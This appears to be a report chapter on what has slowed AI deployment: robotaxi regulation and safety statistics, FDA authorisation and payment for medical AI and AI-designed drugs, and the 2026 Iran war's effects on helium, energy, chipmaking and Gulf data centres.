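Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026) and 271 million by the end of June, an increase of 51 million in one quarter, or about 205 million a year. At that pace, taking the service away for a year would cause about 635 additional injury crashes, about 40 of them serious. Using the rates from Teoh and colleagues, the number of additional injury crashes would be about 250.

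A delay does more harm when the service is growing. Suppose a company drives 205 million miles in its first year, 410 million in its second and 820 million in its third. If a regulator holds up the launch by one year, the company drives nothing in the first year, 205 million miles in the second and 410 million in the third. By the end of the third year it has driven 820 million fewer miles, and people have had about 2,500 more injury crashes. The lost mileage equals what the company would have driven in the last year counted, so a short early delay can seem minor at first and become serious later.

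The estimate assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven mile. If 40 in every 100 robotaxi miles are empty running or trips that nobody would otherwise have made by car, only 60 human-driven miles are replaced, and the number of injury crashes avoided per 100 million robotaxi miles falls from 310 to about 160. The estimate also assumes that the service performs as well as Waymo's does now on city streets. Regulators deciding in 2018 did not have these figures, and nobody has them for freeways today.

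### When an early release goes wrong

Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That argument depends on the cars being safer at release and on the public and regulators continuing to accept them after a bad crash.

Suppose a company releases a car that causes injury crashes at twice the human rate, and it drives 20 million miles before a regulator stops it. It would cause about 75 more injury crashes than human drivers would have, as many as Waymo's fleet now avoids in six weeks. The direct harm is limited, but it falls on different people, such as road workers who never chose to ride in a robotaxi.

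The larger risk is that the programme ends, as happened at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first accounts left out the dragging. The DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, saying that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology, and the company soon stopped driverless service nationwide. Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Teoh and colleagues note that Uber's programme also shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

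If a company releases a year early and the release goes well, it gains a year of service. If the release goes badly, it loses, say, three years. Assuming the same mileage each year, early release is worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 25 percent. Honest reporting probably lowers the chance, because a regulator who trusts the company's reports can restrict the part that failed and leave the rest alone. Waymo kept its city service after its freeway incidents, in which nobody was injured. Cruise's failure did not stop Waymo either, and Waymo drove 13.5 million driverless miles in San Francisco in 2024.

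### How much the rules explain

Arizona asks companies to certify that their cars can obey traffic law but has no staged permits like California's, so comparing the two states gives some idea of how much those permits slow deployment. The total mileage figures below come from Waymo, and the other mileage figures come from Teoh and colleagues.

| | Phoenix | San Francisco area | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|
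| Public service began | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
| Driverless miles in that year | 74,000 | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Driverless miles in 2024 | 20.9 million | 13.5 million | 5.0 million |
| Total to June 2026 | 92.1 million | 82.4 million | 67.1 million |

San Francisco waited two years longer than Phoenix for driverless cars. California's permits probably caused at most two years of delay, and perhaps much less, because San Francisco is harder to drive in. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

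Growth in Phoenix was also slow at first. Waymo drove only about 330,000 miles there in 2021, the service's second calendar year, though Arizona imposed few restrictions. In Los Angeles, it reached 5 million miles in its second year, under stricter rules but with more mature software. California now accounts for 55 percent of Waymo's driverless miles, so strict permits have not kept the company out of a large and attractive market.

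California's rules do not appear to have caused the long wait for Waymo's freeway service, which its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Baron the company had been aiming for since 2009. If they had, Waymo could have started in Phoenix years earlier, but it opened freeway service in Arizona and California on the same day. When it suspended freeway rides in Arizona, Texas and Florida this November, none of those states had ordered it to. In May it also paused service in Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets.

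A state's ban on cars without a driver is enough to explain why it has none. But these bans reduce the national total only if Waymo would otherwise have built more cars for those markets, rather than moving some from Los Angeles, and nobody outside the company knows which it would have done. The rules explain more in trucking, where the dispute over warning signs alone lasted about two years and delayed firms other than Aurora for longer.

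The rules seem to explain a small part of the slow spread of robotaxis so far, and the difficulty of the driving and the cost of building a fleet explain most of it. The rules could matter more as fleets grow. In the summer of 2026, Waymo was driving less than 0.01 percent of the miles Americans drive, which total 3.2 trillion a year. A company ready to add 50,000 cars a year, some of them without steering wheels, would run into the federal cap and the state prohibitions when each year of delay would allow many more crashes than it does now.

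## Medical AI: device approval, payment and drug trials

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell diagnostic software that reads scans, photographs or blood tests, and drugs that researchers designed with AI. The software can get through the FDA in months, but hospitals and insurers may take years to pay for it and build it into their routines. The drugs need the same trials in patients as any other drug, however quickly AI proposed the molecule.

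### Three routes through the FDA

LumineticsCore, originally called IDx-DR, is software that checks photographs of the retina for diabetic damage, a common cause of blindness. It gives a result without a doctor looking at the image. In a 2017 trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, it detected more than mild damage in about 87 percent of the patients who had it and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. The FDA authorised it in April 2018.

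The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that a device's route to authorisation depends on its risk. Most AI devices count as moderate risk, and their makers usually file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. If nothing comparable is on sale and the risk is low or moderate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

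IDx-DR went through De Novo because it was the first device of its kind. A competitor, EyeArt, could then use the 510(k) route in 2020, with IDx-DR as the comparison device. By July 2025, 1,195 of the 1,247 AI devices on the FDA's list had come through 510(k), according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days and a De Novo request within 150, not counting the time a company spends answering questions.

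These routes suit devices that change little after they go on sale, but developers want to keep improving AI software. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022 the law has let a manufacturer include in its first application a "predetermined change control plan" that sets out the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device remains safe and effective. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. If a developer releases four versions and each review takes six months, a plan that covers the last three cuts the total wait from two years to six months. A manufacturer cannot plan for changes it does not foresee, so a switch to a new kind of model would probably still need a new application.

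Some medical software needs no FDA permission because a 2016 law exempts software for administration, patient records, and decision support that lets a professional check the basis of each recommendation. FDA guidance around January 2026 also eased oversight of some wearable devices and decision-support tools, according to Mondaq's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026).

The FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, and none of them uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). About 76 percent are in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Weak test results do not explain the absence of generative AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes a Microsoft system that solved 85.5 percent of a set of difficult published cases, compared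 with 20 percent for doctors working without their usual tools.

The FDA has not yet settled what evidence it wants for these systems. In August 2026 it issued a discussion paper, summarised in The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper, which is not policy, suggests matching the level of scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy, and assessing competence somewhat as medical schools do, with benchmark tests first and then confirmation in clinical use. The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, and to finalise the general guidance on AI devices that it published as a draft in January 2025. Until then, a company with a diagnostic chatbot has the same reason to wait as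 a European software firm with no standard to follow.

### How many devices are in regular use

The FDA's list shows which devices companies may sell, but the best evidence of use comes from insurance claims. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues searched claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for billing codes tied to AI. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye damage, had passed 10,000 claims. By comparison, about 38 million Americans have diabetes, and doctors advise most of them to have their eyes checked regularly. Claims understate use, though, because hospitals often have no separate billing code for the radiology tools they subscribe to.

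Other AI software has spread much faster. In a 2023 survey analysed by Paige Nong and colleagues in Health Affairs, 65 percent of American hospitals said they used predictive models, and most of those hospitals got them from the supplier of their electronic records. Tools that write a doctor's notes from a recorded visit were in broad use by 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and doctors in several hospital systems reported spending up to 83 percent less time on notes. This software generally needs neither FDA authorisation nor a payment code, and it saves doctors time the same day.

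The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, estimates that diagnostic AI often needs another three to five years, including time for regulatory approval, clinical integration and training doctors. It cites a 2022 Brookings article, *Why Is AI Adoption in Health Care Lagging?*, in which the economists Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis used hospital job advertisements to show that adoption was slow and then discussed the likely barriers. They did not measure how long a sample of tools took to get from the laboratory to the clinic, so the figure is a rough expert estimate.

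### Payment and the work inside hospitals

LumineticsCore's timeline fits that estimate. After the FDA authorised it in April 2018, doctors waited until January 2021 for a dedicated billing code. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older and disabled people, set a national price only from January 2022, three years and nine months after authorisation.

American doctors bill for most services using codes that the American Medical Association maintains. A service normally gets a permanent code only if many doctors across the country already provide it. A newer service may get a temporary code, but insurers do not have to pay for it. A manufacturer may therefore struggle to reach the wide use that a permanent code requires, because doctors may not be paid for the service until it has one. For hospital patients, Medicare usually pays a fixed amount per stay, so the hospital bears the cost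 of extra software unless it saves money elsewhere. Medicare can temporarily pay extra, as it did in 2020 for Viz.ai's stroke software, at up to $1,040 per patient.

Medicare's rules long predate digital health tools and in many cases leave no way to pay for them, according to Mondaq's *CMS And FDA Unveil A Digital Health Pilot For Chronic Conditions*. The government's new ACCESS programme, whose first period starts in July 2026, pays organisations for results such as controlled blood pressure and lets them choose the technology. In a linked pilot, the FDA lets participants use some digital devices before it has authorised them. Organisations that join ACCESS cannot also charge Medicare's ordinary fees for the same patients, which may deter some. The programme covers only chronic conditions, so it gives hospitals no new way to pay for software that reads emergency scans.

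Insurers also have little evidence to judge by. Of the devices authorised in 2025 that had clinical studies, only 2.4 percent had data from a randomised trial, according to Stanford HAI. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, cites a review of 691 cleared devices in which manufacturers cited randomised trials for only 1.6 percent, reported patient outcomes for fewer than 1 percent, and later recalled 5.8 percent. A company can get a device authorised faster by showing that it is equivalent to an earlier one, without showing that patients do better, but this can delay payment if the insurer then wants that proof.

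Once a hospital has decided to buy a tool, its technicians connect it to the image archive and patient records, and its doctors decide who receives alerts and how they must respond. Each hospital also has to check the tool on its own patients, who may be older or sicker than those in the developer's data. Nong and colleagues analysed a survey in which 61 percent of the hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy locally. Staff need training in when to overrule the software, and they need practice working without it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6 percent lower after three months of AI support.

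### Why drug trials take years

Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and finding the molecule takes four of them. If AI cuts those four years to one, the total falls to seven years, a 30 percent reduction. Even instant discovery would cut the total by only 40 percent, because testing and review take the other six years.

A drug normally passes through three phases of human trials. The first checks safety in a small group, the second looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. Researchers usually finish one phase before starting the next, because each phase exposes more people than the last to a drug that may harm them or do nothing. In every phase they must find patients who qualify and agree to take part, and wait to see whether the disease responds.

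Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the clearest example of a drug that originated with AI. Software identified TNIK, a protein not previously linked to lung scarring, as a target, and generative AI designed a molecule to block it. A trial in China tested the drug in 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the average.

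The phase 3 trial will enrol 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres and treat each for 52 weeks, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. If each centre enrols one patient every two months, recruitment takes about 14 months and the last patient finishes a year later, 26 months after the start. Doubling the number of centres would cut the total to 19 months. Software that finds suitable patients faster could also shorten recruitment, but not the 52 weeks of treatment. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September, and the trial's lead investigator expected three to four years from the start of phase 3 to approval under favourable conditions.

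Zasocitinib, a daily pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI, although its discoverer, Nimbus Therapeutics, relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda’s zasocitinib proves ‘top-notch’ for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update* reports that two phase 3 trials enrolled 1,801 patients in total. After 16 weeks, psoriasis had improved by at least 90 percent in 61.3 percent of patients on the drug in one trial and 51.9 percent in the other, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). The figures were 5 and 4 percent for placebo, and 16.8 and 15.9 percent for apremilast, an older pill.

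The Japanese company Takeda bought zasocitinib in December 2022, reported success in both trials three years later, and expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda has priority review, under which the FDA aims to decide within about six months of accepting an application instead of ten. The FDA's review therefore accounts for roughly half a year of the more than four years between the purchase and the expected decision. Takeda spent most of the rest on testing, analysis and preparing its application.

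The FDA has recently tried to shorten both drug trials and its own reviews. In June 2025 it announced a voucher for drugs it considers national priorities, promising a decision in one to two months. Cutting a ten-month review to one month would shorten a ten-year path by 7.5 percent. In February 2026 the agency's leaders wrote that one pivotal trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough, where the FDA had usually asked for two. Companies often run the two trials at the same time, as Takeda did, so the change reduces costs and the number of patients needed more than it saves time. It should save time in rare diseases, where both trials have to recruit from the same few patients.

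AI could help more by choosing better drugs. If it raised the approval rate for drugs entering human trials from, say, 10% to 20%, the same trials would yield twice as many medicines, though each would take as long as before. Two promising drugs are too few to show whether AI has that effect.

### The sepsis predictor

The strongest argument for delaying medical AI comes from software that hospitals could use without FDA review. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis predictor when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside evaluation in 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

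Wong and colleagues checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, about 7 percent. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

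At the threshold tested, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of hospital stays. Only 12 percent of those alerts concerned a patient with sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed 1,709 cases. It had some value, because it identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7 percent of all sepsis patients. But it also raised thousands of false alarms.

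The evaluation used ten months of existing records and needed no new patients or experimental treatment. Researchers can test software this way, unlike drugs, as long as the inputs do not give away the diagnosis. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in 2024 that the model did little better than chance when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, so it had partly been detecting that doctors already suspected an infection.

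Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022, recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients, and stopped using antibiotic orders as an input. In the same year the FDA advised that software warning of urgent conditions such as sepsis counts as a medical device. In April 2024 it authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, through its De Novo pathway. Stanford HAI lists sepsis prediction among the tools gaining ground in hospitals. Epic's old figures are therefore weak evidence about current products, but they are still a good reason to test each product on patients whose data its developer has never seen.

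### Rules, offices, biology and hospitals

| Cause of delay | Diagnostic software | Drug designed with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Months to show equivalence; no settled evidence standard for generative AI | Controlled trials before sale |
| Administrative capacity | For LumineticsCore, 33 months to a billing code and 12 more to a national price | About half a year of priority review |
| Biology | Little, if researchers can test on stored records | 16 weeks for psoriasis and 52 for lung scarring, plus recruitment |
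| Hospital practice | Connection, local checks and training, repeated in each hospital | Little, since doctors already know how to prescribe a pill |

For diagnostic software, most of the lag comes after authorisation, from payment and hospital work. Rules as well as limited capacity delay payment. The requirement that many doctors already use a service would hold up a new tool even if the offices that issue codes worked faster. That requirement is a better candidate for reform than the FDA's review, which already takes only months. AI in medical devices sold in the EU will also face the AI Act's duties from August 2028.

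A shortage of FDA reviewers does not seem to have slowed the authorisation of ordinary AI devices much. In March 2025 the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, while promising to spare reviewers, and a 43-day shutdown that autumn stopped the agency from accepting new applications that required a fee. The FDA still authorised 258 AI devices in 2025, compared with 253 in 2024. Staffing may matter more for generative AI, because companies won't know what to submit until the agency writes the guidance.

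For drugs, delays caused by biology are hard to separate from delays caused by the requirement to test on people. The FDA could approve rentosertib sooner if it accepted earlier signs of benefit, such as 12 weeks of lung measurements instead of 52. But it would then be relying on the kind of result that phase 3 trials are meant to check, for a disease in which patients need to know whether the benefit lasts.

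## The 2026 Iran war: energy, helium and data centres in the Gulf

In the cases so far, rules and procedures delayed AI while chips and fuel kept arriving, but a war can interrupt the supply of both. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and within days Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG) and a third of its helium passed through the strait. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on both, and AI companies were counting on the Gulf states for data centres and money. The war is now in its tenth month, long enough to check early forecasts against events.

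### Nine months of closures and ceasefires

In March Iran attacked merchant ships and struck Ras Laffan, the complex where Qatar liquefies its gas and extracts helium. Qatar's state energy company stopped production there. The US and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire on 8 April, but few ships returned, and on 13 April the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. On 17 June the two governments signed a memorandum under which the US would lift its blockade and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz. The deal lasted three weeks. Iran hit several ships in early July, the US restored its blockade, and by 14 August traffic was close to a standstill, as Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*.

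In the autumn, oil exporters began sending small tankers through the Strait of Hormuz with their tracking systems off, then transferring the cargo to larger ships outside, according to ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026). Iran responded with more attacks. A British monitoring centre counted 31 in October, compared with 53 in total from March to September. At the end of November one tracker counted 5.4 commercial crossings a day, down from 84.8 before the war, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. That count leaves out ships that hide their position, and the US military says it has protected more than 4,000 crossings in recent months. Gulf oil exports fell only modestly in November, according to a round-up of media reports, AVDD's *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*.

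No settlement is in sight. Iran says it will keep the Strait of Hormuz closed until the US meets seven conditions, which include lifting sanctions (Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026)). A projectile hit an LNG tanker there on 2 December. On 5 December Iran's Revolutionary Guards reported explosions and fires on five oil tankers, and hours later Iranian media reported that another tanker had hit a mine (Enikos' *«Κόλαση» στο Ορμούζ* (2026)).

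### Epoch AI's forecast

On 10 April, two days into the first ceasefire, the research institute Epoch AI published *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), which considered what would happen if the strait stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that the war would probably not derail the construction of data centres, but could slow it in some regions and interrupt investment from the Gulf. The author disclaimed any expertise in oil, gas or helium. The strait did stay mostly closed, so the forecast can fairly be judged against what happened.

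| Part of the supply chain | How the war could disrupt it | Risk | Importance for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | Energy, helium | Low | Critically high |
| Data centres in the US | Energy | Low | High |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | Energy | Medium | Medium |
| Data centres in the Gulf | Attacks, political risk | Medium to high | Medium |
| Investment from the Gulf | Lost oil and gas income, caution | High | Medium to high |

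Epoch AI rated the chip factories as safe because they are so profitable. Let *e* be the share of its revenue that a company spends on some input, and *m* its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of running the business. If the input becomes *k* times as expensive and the company cannot raise its own prices, the margin falls by *e*(*k* − 1). Profit disappears when

*k* = 1 + *m*/*e*.

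TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, used 25,000 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's consumption. Epoch AI estimates that this cost about $3 billion, or under 3 percent of revenue. If electricity were 3 percent of revenue and TSMC's margin were 50 percent, electricity would have to become nearly 18 times as expensive before TSMC stopped making money. Gas prices in Europe and Asia had risen by about 70 percent by April. Gas generates 30 to 40 percent of electricity in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea, but even if power prices there had also risen by 70 percent, TSMC's margin would have fallen by only about two percentage points.

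TSMC's customers could also absorb some of the cost. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells an AI processor for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000 for it, and the suppliers spend $5,000 making it. If the war raised the suppliers' costs by a fifth, the extra $1,000 would be 2.5 percent of the final price.

A physical shortage of power would be worse than a high price, because even a very profitable factory can't run in a blackout. Epoch AI expected Taiwan and South Korea to ration power to other businesses before chip factories. In April, TSMC's finance chief said the Taiwanese authorities had secured enough LNG to last until at least May and were looking for more (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *TSMC no prevé que la guerra en Oriente Medio interrumpa el suministro*).

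Data centres need far more electricity than chip factories, but most AI data centres are in the US, where gas prices barely moved. American export terminals were already at full capacity before the war, so foreign buyers could not import more American gas.

In Europe and Asia, the effect depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. Epoch AI cites an estimate that an Nvidia H100 processor uses about $1,000 of electricity a year at American prices and brings in more than $15,000 in rent. An owner who has already paid for the processor does better to keep it running even if electricity becomes several times as expensive. A new buyer must also recover the purchase price, which may leave little profit. Doubling the power price would take another 6 or 7 percent of the rent, enough to cause a loss on a project with an expected profit margin of 5 percent.

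Epoch AI therefore thought the war might lead developers to cancel some planned data centres in Europe and Asia, though they could build some of them in the US instead. Those developers would then have to wait for a US grid connection.

### What helium does in a chip factory

Many steps in chipmaking take place in a vacuum chamber, where an electrically charged gas cuts patterns into a silicon wafer and heats it. A vacuum carries almost no heat away, so the machine feeds a thin layer of helium between the wafer and the chilled plate that holds it. Helium conducts heat well and does not react with the wafer. Without it, some parts of the wafer would get hotter than others and the patterns would come out uneven. Technicians also flush equipment with helium and use it to find leaks, because its small atoms slip through tiny gaps.

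Chipmakers need helium for more than 30 steps in making the most advanced processors and for 20 in making the newest high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in AI processors, according to the Indian magazine Business Today. Other non-reactive gases would be far more expensive (Marketplace, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*, 2026).

Newer chips need more helium than older ones, but the most striking figure for how much more looks unreliable. Danish Faruqui, head of the consultancy Fab Economics, told Business Today that helium use has risen from 8–10 litres of liquid per wafer in a process introduced almost twenty years ago to about 240 litres in the latest one. But 240 litres of liquid helium makes roughly 170 cubic metres of gas. At that rate, about 220,000 wafers would use up all the helium that chipmakers worldwide buy in a year, and they process millions of wafers.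 Faruqui may have meant litres of gas.

Before the war, Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium a year, and the US about 81 million. Producers extract helium from natural gas, so Qatar's helium production stopped when it stopped liquefying gas. Qatar said it would need at least three years to return Ras Laffan to full operation (CBS News, *Helium is way more important than you might think*), so part of the shortage would continue even after a peace deal. Taiwan had become very dependent on Qatari helium. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) puts Qatar's share of Taiwan's helium imports at nearly 88 percent in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. *AI & Data Centers* (The Asia Group, 2026), a consultancy analysis, gives 69 percent for the whole Gulf.

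On 10 July China banned helium exports (Xinhua's *China imposes temporary export ban on helium* (2026)). Its commerce ministry said that China is a net importer and wanted to secure domestic supply, according to Global Times' *China will adjust helium export management as supply-demand landscape evolves*. The ban therefore takes little gas off the world market, but it stops Chinese firms from refining helium and reselling it to factories elsewhere in Asia, while they still compete for imports. Russia had also restricted its exports (China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026)).

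Prices rose most for buyers without long-term contracts. Business Today reported that by July helium for chipmaking cost about 50 percent more under contract than before the war, while the spot price, for immediate delivery, had doubled to between $85 and $110 a litre. A former executive at the gas supplier Air Liquide told CBS News in the autumn that spot prices had tripled. A tripled price would wipe out the profit of a company with a 50 percent margin only if the company had spent a quarter of its revenue on helium before the war, and helium is a small part of a chipmaker's costs.

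### Who went short

Suppose the world's helium supply is 100 units and chipmakers use 20, which is about their real share. If the war removes 33 units and chipmakers keep all of their 20, everyone else has 47 instead of 80, a cut of 41 percent. The true cut is smaller because suppliers have drawn on underground reserves and American producers have raised exports by 70 percent since the war began.

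Chipmakers can keep their share of the helium supply by outbidding other buyers, because a factory that runs out loses a batch of processors worth many times the gas. Hospitals and universities have fixed budgets, and their income does not rise with the price of helium. Joe Sachleben runs a University of Chicago laboratory that uses helium-cooled magnets in work on cancer and Alzheimer's drugs. His supplier offered him half of what he had used the year before, and he told CBS News that he had to decide which machines to sacrifice. A backup supplier later warned that it was about to run out.

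Ordinary chipmakers also lose out to AI chipmakers. Polar Semiconductor, a Minnesota company that makes chips for cars, data centre servers and the US military, buys helium from three suppliers, and one has rationed its supply. The Asia Group thinks smaller factories in Malaysia and Vietnam are more exposed because they have thinner margins, smaller reserves and less diplomatic support.

Memory chip prices have also risen, because AI companies have bid so much for memory that some chips cost ten times what they did a year ago, and Microsoft's Xbox costs 33 percent more (Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*). Higher electronics prices in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the war has disrupted chipmaking.

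### Did chip output fall?

TSMC's sales show no sign of disruption from the war. In April, TSMC said it had several helium suppliers and a safety stock, and expected no near-term effect on its operations (AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026)). Its revenue in every month from March to August was at least 17 percent higher than a year earlier, according to TSMC's *2026 Monthly Revenue* (2026). In October, revenue reached NT$587 billion, or about $18 billion, 41 percent more than in March (ANI's *TSMC October revenue surges 59.7% YoY to USD 17.61 billion* (2026)).

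A company can increase its revenue without selling more wafers by raising prices or selling a larger share of expensive ones. TSMC began large-scale sales of a new generation of chips during the year, but these made up only 8 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter, too little to explain the growth on their own. Price increases may explain some of it.

The size of helium stocks is better evidence that TSMC replaced most of its Qatari supply. Business Today reports that leading chip factories usually hold enough helium for two to six weeks, or up to eight at strategically important sites, and that those with advanced recycling could last six to ten weeks without deliveries. The Strait of Hormuz closed nine months ago. If TSMC had not replaced most of its Qatari helium, it would have run out by early summer and its revenue would have fallen.

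The war has not visibly reduced TSMC's profits either. Its finance chief warned in April that more expensive gases and chemicals could do so. In the third quarter the operating margin was 58.7 percent. The gross margin, which counts only the direct costs of production, fell by 1.3 points to 66.4 percent, which he attributed mainly to the cost of starting up the new generation of chips (Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026)). TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment this year, up from the $52 billion to $56 billion it planned in April, and has nearly 25 building projects under way (张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*).

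TSMC's chief executive told shareholders in June that demand exceeded what the company could make (The News International's *AI demand is so high 'we can only produce so much'* (2026)). If its factories were already running at full capacity, more helium would not have produced more chips. Otherwise, TSMC might have sold more in peacetime.

### When outbidding would stop working

Chipmakers can outbid other users for helium only while those users have some to give up. The US and Qatar together produced about three quarters of the world's supply. If the US also stopped exporting, the remaining producers would supply about 46 million cubic metres a year, based on last year's output. Chipmakers worldwide use about 38 million. US chipmakers would still have American helium, but the rest would need most of what remained, leaving hospitals outside the US with almost none.

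Governments would probably intervene long before that point. China's export ban already prevents Taiwanese companies from buying Chinese helium at any price. The Pentagon has asked some weapons makers, which also need helium, to quadruple production of certain weapons. Epoch AI thinks Washington may ensure Taiwan gets enough LNG if chip production is threatened, and The Asia Group thinks governments could help find other supplies of helium, including from the US. Such help seems likely because American AI companies rely on TSMC, but the supply of AI chips would then depend on a political decision in Washington.

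A factory with six weeks of helium can keep running after a sudden cut in supply only if new deliveries arrive within that time, and suppliers must ship liquid helium at −269°C. In March buyers found other sources in time. A second large loss would be harder to replace, since American exporters have already raised their sales and suppliers have drawn on their reserves.

The helium shortage could also slow AI deployment by disrupting the supply of cheap parts. Besides processors, data centres need power chips, hard disks and optical fibre, whose manufacturers use helium but have much thinner margins than TSMC. The owner of a $40 billion data centre would pay ten times the normal price for a missing five-dollar part, but the small factory that makes it may not learn this until it has lost its helium to a richer bidder.

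TSMC's and Nvidia's high margins depend on demand for AI. If AI companies cut their orders because they could no longer raise money, TSMC and Nvidia would have less money to outbid other helium buyers, though they would also need less helium.

### Data centres and investors in the Gulf

In early March, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain, disrupting the company's cloud services. According to *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), this was the first time military action had disrupted the services of a major American technology company. Iran's Revolutionary Guards also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction for OpenAI with a planned initial capacity of about 1 gigawatt. It is part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus.

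The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together planned 8 to 10 gigawatts of computing power for AI. Soliman, a researcher at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argued in May that Iran had not deterred them. Gulf governments see AI as the future of their economies after oil, he wrote, and they still have money, cheap energy and a useful location. A request from South Asia takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to reach a Gulf data centre and return, compared with 150 to 200 for one on the American east coast. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's state-owned investment fund would go ahead.

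Soliman also points out that air defences stopped about 95 percent of Iran's missiles and drones. By 6 May Iran had launched 7,409 of them, and 403 had hit something. But 403 hits in ten weeks may not reassure a company considering spending $30 billion to $50 billion, his estimate of the cost of a single gigawatt. He relies partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who have reason to sound confident.

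The American companies have been more cautious. Soliman wrote that most had kept quiet about their plans, that some were waiting, and that projects could "quickly ramp back up" once the outlook was clearer. So some work had apparently slowed by May. He added that much would depend on a lasting agreement between Washington and Tehran, which they still have not reached. The Gulf projects are therefore probably late, though public statements do not show by how much.

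Delays to data centres in the Gulf would slow AI only a little worldwide. Epoch AI doubted that the region would ever host more than about 10 percent of the world's AI data centres, and noted that energy costs more in the UAE than in the US. If chips are the bottleneck, those meant for Abu Dhabi could be used in Texas instead. Users in the region would lose most, because their services would respond more slowly or arrive later. Even so, an extra tenth of a second would hardly matter to an insurer in Mumbai settling a claim.

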